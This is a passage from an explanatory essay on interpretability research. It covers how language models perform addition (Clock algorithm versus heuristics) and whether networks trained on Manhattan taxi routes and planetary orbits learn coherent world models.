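| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | ends in 95 |

The dial with period 100 already gives the last two digits, but neighbouring numbers on it are only 3.6 degrees apart, so a small error could turn 95 into 94 or 96. On the dial with period 2, neighbouring numbers are on opposite sides, so it can rule out both mistakes.

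Kantamneni and Tegmark traced the procedure through GPT-J's layers. Attention heads bring the dials for both numbers to the last token, layers 14 to 18 build the dials for the sum, and later layers turn them into an answer. When they replaced the input to the most important neurons with values calculated from the dials, the model kept about 75 per cent of the performance it had with the real values.

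They could not isolate the step that combines two angles into one. They suspect that the model uses trigonometric identities such as

cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b,

but they did not find this calculation in the network. They also allow that the Clock algorithm may be only one of several methods that a model uses together.

### One mechanism, described twice

The two accounts are closer than their titles suggest. If a neuron is active whenever a sum is odd, Nikankin and colleagues would count it as a heuristic, and Kantamneni and Tegmark would count it as part of the dial with period 2. Beckmann and Queloz describe calculations of remainders as "numerous independent heuristics". Their example is Anthropic's Claude 3.5, which adds 36 and 59 by combining an estimate of about 92 with separate calculations that the sum ends in 95 and that it ends in 5.

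The best evidence that both accounts can describe one mechanism comes from *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026), which tested Llama-3.1-8B on questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The model added 6 and 8 to get 14 and then converted 14 to February, rather than moving six places around the circle in which it represents the months. When the researchers transferred the relevant activity from this question to an ordinary addition problem, the model tended to answer 14, and it tended to answer February when they transferred activity from "6 + 8 =" to a question about months.

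Much of the addition takes place in 28 neurons, about 0.2 per cent of those in a single layer. Switching them off reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95 to 24 per cent, while switching off all the other neurons in the layer reduced it only to 86 per cent.

Each of the 28 neurons follows a simple rule that looks like a heuristic on its own. For example, one responds to questions about time when the starting hour is a multiple of five and the number of hours to add leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by five. The neurons form groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Each neuron pushes the result in a particular direction on its group's dial, and the pushes within a group add up to the correct angle for the sum. Switching off only the two neurons with period 2 made the model give more probability to neighbouring numbers that were odd when the answer was even, or even when it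 was odd.

For this layer, "many neurons with simple rules" and "a procedure that adds angles" describe the same mechanism in different detail, as the gates and the carry rule do for the adder. The second description is shorter, because one sentence about adding angles covers all six groups. It also explains why the same neurons work for numbers, months, weekdays and hours, which there would be no reason to expect if the model had learned a separate collection of tricks for each task.

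The Clock algorithm also doesn't need to carry the one, because each dial works directly with the full numbers. This may be why Llama 3.1 8B lost almost no accuracy when Sutter and colleagues deleted its supposed carry variable.

The accounts are still rival explanations of other cases. Feucht and colleagues studied only addition in one model, and they think they missed some neurons with longer periods. Nikankin and colleagues also studied subtraction, multiplication and division, and found that for each operation, roughly 45 per cent of the important neurons were important only for that operation. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that their dials captured less of what the model used for multiplication and whole-number division than for addition. A list of heuristics may still be the best available description of those operations.

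Good predictions alone may not settle such disputes. Small networks trained to add numbers that wrap around, like hours on a clock face, can learn either the Clock algorithm or a variant called Pizza. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports that a formula for either algorithm explains 81 per cent of the variation in artificial data generated by the other. To tell them apart, the study measured how much more variation the Clock formula explained once the Pizza formula was added to it. The gain was 19 percentage points in artificial Pizza data but at most 0.12 points in the study's trained networks, so these networks were not using Pizza. A similar test for quantity comparison would need a formula that lets the exact rule produce a step instead of a straight line.

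### Common shifts and short shifts

A model may also use both a procedure and a memorised shortcut for the same task. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, argue that this is normal for language models, whose answers come from many parallel mechanisms of uneven reliability. GPT-4's behaviour alone shows this on the shift cipher, since it did better on shifts that take few moves and also on the common shift of 13. Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, also found both patterns in Claude 3 and Llama 3.1 when the models decoded a word one letter at a time. The success at 13 points to memorisation, because that shift takes the most moves to undo (a shift of 25 takes only one move in the other direction). In a statistical analysis of GPT-4's answers, the number of moves, the frequency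 of the shift and the frequency of the decoded word each had a clear effect. GPT-4 also seemed able to bypass its written steps. With common words and a shift of 13, it wrote at least one wrong letter and still gave the right final word in 55 of 100 cases, compared with 34 for a shift of 4.

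## Networks trained on taxi routes and planetary orbits

Researchers learned how GPT-4 decodes a cipher by comparing common shifts with rare ones. Researchers have also changed the conditions for networks that ordinarily perform almost perfectly, some giving directions through Manhattan and others predicting the orbits of planets. Many of these networks did badly under the changed conditions, and the researchers concluded that the networks had no coherent model of their domain. In 2026, another group looked inside one of the Manhattan networks and found a nearly complete street map.

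### A street with four junctions

A hypothetical taxi drives on a straight two-way street with four junctions. It starts at A and drives one block east (E) or west (W) at a time.

```
A --- B --- C --- D
```

Only E is legal at A, only W is legal at D, and both are legal at B and C. Suppose we train a network only on lists of legal moves. Checking that the next move it predicts is legal is a weak test. On a street with 1,000 junctions, the rule "E and W are always legal" is exactly right at 998 of them, even though it doesn't track where the taxi is.

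*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proposed two stronger tests based on the Myhill–Nerode theorem, a result from the 1950s about systems with a finite number of states. According to the theorem, if such a system has no superfluous states, then for any two of its states, some sequence of moves is possible from one but not from the other. For example, B and C allow the same next move, but "E, E" is possible from B but not from C.

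The same-place test uses two routes that end at the same junction. "E" and "E, E, W" both end at B, so a network that has learned the street should accept the same continuations after either route. The different-places test uses routes that end at different junctions. A network should accept "E, E" after the route "E", which ends at B, and reject it after "E, E", which ends at C. A network counts as accepting a continuation if it gives every move in it a probability above one per cent.

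Both tests are necessary. A rule that allows every continuation passes the same-place test perfectly, because it accepts the same continuations after every route, but it fails the different-places test. A network that memorised routes separately, without representing where they meet, would fail the same-place test.

### Taxi routes through Manhattan

The map that Vafa and colleagues used has 4,580 junctions and 9,846 streets. Each training example gave the start and destination of a ride, followed by directions such as N or SW. The researchers trained one transformer on shortest routes and another on random walks, without giving either one the map.

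On ordinary tests, both networks chose a legal next turn nearly every time. The one trained on shortest routes found the shortest route for 97 per cent of new pairs of start and destination. The researchers then ran their two tests and also introduced detours by replacing the network's choice at each turn, with a fixed probability, by a random legal turn.

| | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on random walks |
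|---|---|---|
| Same-place test | 10% | 50% |
| Different-places test | 20% | 100% |
| Valid rides without detours | 99% | 99% |
| Valid rides, 1% chance of a detour at each turn | 69% | 99% |
| Valid rides, 10% chance | 8% | 100% |
| Valid rides, 75% chance | 0% | 74% |

A program with the true map would score 100 per cent in every row. Quanta's article seems to be referring to the fall from 99 to 69 per cent when it describes the effect of blocking one per cent of the streets. In the experiment, all the streets stayed open and only single turns changed.

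Vafa and colleagues also used 6,400 rides to try to draw the map implied by the random-walk network's directions. Their procedure used real streets wherever it could and added a false one only when a ride couldn't be drawn without it. The resulting map had streets labelled north-west that ran east, and many that would have needed flyovers. To test whether occasional errors could explain this, the researchers changed random turns in correct rides at the network's own error rate and drew the map again. The new map looked much more like Manhattan. They concluded that the networks were "very far from recovering the true street map of New York City".

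### A good map and a lost driver

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the internal activations of the random-walk network. For each junction, they averaged the activations over many rides that reached it to get a typical pattern. Comparing new activations with these patterns identified the taxi's position with at least 90 per cent accuracy for 99.6 per cent of junctions.

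They also tested whether the network uses this information. When a taxi was one block from its destination, they changed the network's activations to represent a different junction, from which another turn would reach the same destination. In 93 per cent of 200 cases, the network produced the correct turn for the new junction. It never produced that turn without the change, and did so in only 8 per cent of cases when they inserted the pattern of a random junction. Changing the representation changed the output to match, as it did with OthelloGPT's board.

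The network also represents the direction of the destination. When Beckmann and colleagues removed this "compass", the turns remained legal but the taxi became much worse at reaching distant destinations.

The failures have to do with how the network stores the map. It packs the patterns for thousands of junctions into a small part of its activity, so they overlap. When a ride has already been long and the destination is still far away, the pattern for the true junction becomes weak, and the pattern for another junction may become stronger. The network still has the map but loses its position on it, and makes a turn that would be legal somewhere else. Situations with at least 60 moves made and at least 20 still to go were 0.1 per cent of those in training, but 5.4 per cent of those in the rides used to draw the map.

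This probably explains why routes with random errors produced a better map in 2024 than the network's routes did. A lost driver's errors are not random, because they fit some other junction. When drawn from the true junction, they look like impossible streets.

The same-place test had measured more than whether the network recognised the same place. Beckmann and colleagues inspected 146 pairs of routes that ended at the same junction. The network's activity indicated the correct junction after both routes in every pair, including the 94 pairs that failed the test. The failures arose later, during the continuations. When the researchers kept the routes but moved the destination further away, the score fell from 98 to 17 per cent.

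They then strengthened the pattern for the correct junction after every move. The share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5 to 97.3 per cent, and the same-place score rose from 52 to 69 per cent. On a test that often forced the taxi to take the legal turn the network gave the lowest probability, successful rides rose from 63 to 72 per cent. Losing track of position is therefore a cause of the failures, but this repair removed only some of them.

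The shortest-route network is a different matter.

| | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on random walks |
|---|---|---|
| Junctions identified with at least 90% accuracy | 12.7% | 99.6% |
| Junctions where changing the position usually produced the right turn | 14.9% | 94.0% |
| Next junctions correctly predicted from activity and a turn | 23.5% | 89.2% |
| Typical error when steering by the compass | 25.8° | 18.1° |

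The shortest-route network has a usable sense of direction but no comparable map, which is consistent with its failure on detours. It is also smaller than the random-walk network, but size doesn't explain the difference. A network of the larger size, trained on slightly varied shortest routes, was hardly better at identifying junctions (17.1 per cent). The training routes matter more, probably because shortest routes never include what happens after a wrong turn. In Othello, training on random games had a similar advantage over training on championship games.

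Other changes to training also help. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) describes networks that learn to predict their own next internal state as well as the next turn. In a comparison by Beckmann and colleagues, this training raised the share of correctly predicted next junctions from 82 to 95 per cent, but the same-place score rose only from 52 to 56. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports that learning to predict several turns ahead improved both the same-place score and the response to detours, even with shortest routes.

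### Learning new tasks about orbits

The taxi tests examine an already trained network. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) instead tested how a network learns something new, using what they call an inductive bias probe. A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to generalise from a few examples in one way rather than another.

Suppose that, on the street with four junctions, B has a café and C does not. We tell the network that "E" leads to a café and "E, E" does not, and then ask about "E, E, W". A network that generalises by place should answer that this route leads to a café, because it also ends at B. We can repeat this with many invented facts to test whether the network's guesses depend on the places or on something else about the routes.

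For the planetary version, Vafa and colleagues simulated ten million solar systems and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next positions of the planets and their sun. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals about two million kilometres wide and treated each interval as a separate token. The model's predictions explained more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in new orbits.

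In Newtonian mechanics, the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies determine what happens next. The researchers made up 100 small tasks whose answers depended only on these quantities, and retrained a copy of the network on each. The copies often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states, and different answers for orbits in very similar states.

They also retrained the network to predict the force between a planet and its sun. Newton's law gives its strength as

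F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance and G is a constant. They then used symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, on the network's predictions for five samples of solar systems. It returned a different formula each time, such as

F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) and F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁).

Three of the five formulas did not contain the distance. As a control, the researchers gave the true state to a simple method that bases each prediction on the two most similar examples. Symbolic regression recovered Newton's law from this method's predictions in all five samples, so the task was feasible. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network had learned "piecemeal heuristics rather than a compact world model".

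The formulas are good evidence that the retrained network does not follow Newton's law, but not that it follows five other laws. Symbolic regression always returns a formula, even for predictions that have no simple pattern.

The results for Othello were more mixed. In the inductive bias probe, networks tended to treat different boards alike if they allowed the same legal moves. But a transformer already trained to predict moves learned to judge which player had more discs with 95.6 per cent accuracy, compared with 75.4 per cent for one that started from random weights. Beckmann and colleagues found the same grouping by legal moves in the random-walk taxi network, alongside its map. The grouping is useful there because a network that confuses two junctions with the same legal turns will still choose a legal turn.

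The probe also changes the network it is supposed to test. *The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026) found that retraining an orbital network on a narrow set of examples erased its information about speed and distance, but not about mass. Without distance, the network can't express an inverse-square law, yet a method that left the weights unchanged recovered an approximate one. Vafa and colleagues set out to test how a network learns, not what its fixed activity represents, so this doesn't refute them. But it does mean that a failed probe isn't enough by itself to show that the original network lacked the information.

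### Kepler's model and Newton's

In the early seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses and predicted them very accurately without a law of force. As Vafa and colleagues point out, Newton's later law applied to many problems that Kepler's ellipses did not. Kepler would have failed a test that required him to calculate forces, even though he had a good model of orbits, and a network might fail the same test for the same reason.

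In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) trained transformers that contain something like either model. They first found that the original network represented space poorly. Tokens for neighbouring intervals started out unrelated, and after training the best linear readout still explained only 86 per cent of the variation in the coordinates. In the network's representation, a circular orbit looked like four blurred clouds, which is a bad basis for calculating distances.

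Liu and colleagues therefore gave their own networks continuous coordinates. They added noise during training to keep small errors from building up, as they do in the unstable heat rule. They also varied how many past positions a network could use. The table shows how much variation a linear probe could explain in two kinds of quantity.

| | Network sees 2 positions | Network sees 100 positions |
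|---|---|---|
| Gravitational force | 99.9% | about 90% |
| Shape and orientation of the ellipse | about 90% | 99.8% |

Two positions are enough for Newton's method because they give the planet's place and, through the difference between them, its velocity. If the time step is short,

next position ≈ 2 × present position − previous position + (time step)² × acceleration.

The acceleration points towards the sun, and its size is 1/r² in the units that Liu and colleagues use. Suppose a planet on a circular orbit is at (1, 0) and was at (0.9801, −0.1987) one time step of 0.2 earlier. The rule gives its next position as (2 − 0.9801 − 0.04, 0.1987), or (0.9799, 0.1987). The true next position is (0.9801, 0.1987).

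This is a local rule in time, and the networks restricted to local information represented the force most precisely. A network given a hundred positions can instead fit an ellipse and continue along it. This model is less fundamental, but it gave better long-range predictions because the fit averages out noise.

The evidence from planetary orbits is weaker than the evidence for the Manhattan map. Liu and colleagues did not change the represented force or ellipse to see whether the predicted orbit would change too, and even the "wrong" quantities were about 90 per cent readable. They also found the ellipses in their own networks, so we can't conclude that the original network was following Kepler.

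For some orbits, testing predictions can't distinguish between the possible force laws. *The Dynamics of Discoverability* (2026) compares gravity with an imaginary spring that pulls harder as the planet moves away. On a circular orbit the distance never changes, so with suitable constants both produce the same motion. At twice the distance, gravity would be a quarter as strong and the spring's pull would be twice as strong. A network trained only on circular orbits of one size would have no evidence favoring either law.

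Other changes to training have had partial success. In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) trained networks to predict a planet's next position and also its angular momentum, which stays constant along an orbit. The average squared error of long forecasts fell from 1.08 to 0.14 squared astronomical units (one astronomical unit is the distance from the Earth to the Sun). Networks trained without this change varied a great deal between runs, but in a later comparison the change helped in all five pairs of runs.

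Christou and colleagues also gave networks a few examples of the true forces. Their best method for this test measured positions relative to the star and trained the network to predict how its representation of the same body would change. On a scale where 1 means every predicted force points in the right direction, it scored 0.54, compared with 0.34 for an ordinary network. When they doubled the star's mass, the scores fell to 0.41 and 0.27. The better network has learned something about gravity that carries over to new conditions, but its predictions are still far from those of Newton's law.

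Networks with a different design can come closer to a known law. In *JEPA-Anything* (2026), a network learned from simulated positions and velocities, and the frequencies in its internal activity followed Kepler's rule that a planet's orbital frequency is proportional to its orbit's size to the power −1.5, with a measured power of −1.4991. *Foundation Models for Astrophysics* (2026) notes that researchers have also recovered Newton's law from a network built to represent bodies and the forces between pairs of them, though part of that network's structure came from its designers.

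### Street maps and simulators pass the tests

The level reply can't explain these failures. A street-map program could store 9,846 entries, one for each street, and look up one entry after every turn:

next junction = entry for (present junction, turn).

Each step is local, and no single entry is a map. The program still passes both Myhill–Nerode tests, because every route to a junction leaves it in the same state. After a detour, it can search for a new route from wherever the taxi is. An orbit simulator that repeats the two-position rule is just as local and uses the same law of force in every solar system.

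Vafa and colleagues mainly tested the networks by comparing outputs, so they never broke the networks down into small rules that might have hidden a larger pattern. The reply that every simulator looks like a heap of heuristics from close up therefore doesn't address the argument in these studies. Beckmann and colleagues offer a better defence of the random-walk network, because they identify the map, show that the network uses it, and explain many of the errors.

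However, a network that fails under changed conditions isn't necessarily a bag of heuristics. The network trained on shortest routes seems to have little of a map, but the one trained on random walks has a good map that it sometimes fails to use. A network that fits ellipses has a model of orbits but not of forces. People have similar limits. Someone can know a city well and still get lost in fog, or drive there for years without being able to draw its streets.

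The networks behind these findings had at most 1.5 billion parameters and learned only from directions, moves or coordinates. Vafa and colleagues also ran a small test on general language models from 2025, including OpenAI's o3. For each of five solar systems, they gave each model 450 positions and the force values at ten of them, without saying that the values were forces. Most of the models' estimates for the other positions were poor. These results don't establish a limit for the systems of late 2026, which have much broader training and can write and run a simulator when a task calls for one.

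### Behaviour and inner evidence

The taxi studies raise the question of whether a network's behaviour or its internal activity should count for more as evidence when the two seem to disagree. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that evidence from internal activity must be anchored in behaviour across many contexts. They mainly ask whether language models have beliefs, desires and intentions, and they treat research on world models as part of the question about belief.

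If a probe finds activity that distinguishes true sentences from false ones, that activity might stand for truth or for what most experts think. Or the model might only accept the sentences for some practical purpose, as a lawyer can accept a client's story in court without believing it. With people, we tell belief from acceptance by changing the evidence or the stakes and observing what they do. Friedman and Duede doubt that current probes can make such distinctions.

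They draw on a 2017 paper by the neuroscientist John Krakauer and colleagues, who argued that nobody would discover flight by studying an ostrich feather. In one of the paper's examples, researchers tested electric fish with signals that covered the whole body. They discovered a filtering mechanism only after they observed how the fish catch prey and imitated the narrower signals that prey produce.

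The opposite view is that whether a network has a world model depends on its inner structure, as Fodor thought about beliefs. The Manhattan map gives this view some support. The strange directions could have come from a bad map or from a good map used badly, and researchers had to look inside the network to find out which.

But the discovery also depended on behaviour. We can say that the network uses its patterns for junctions as a map because changing them changed its next turn. Someone who only read the taxi's position during ordinary rides would have found almost perfect accuracy and little sign that the network would get lost on long rides. Friedman and Duede accept that studying inner mechanisms can produce important results, and Beckmann and colleagues hold that neither good behaviour nor a faithful representation is enough alone.

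The changed positions are better evidence than the detours about whether the random-walk network contains a map, because that question concerns its inner structure. But for deciding whether to trust its directions on a long ride, how it behaves on detours matters more than whether it contains a map.
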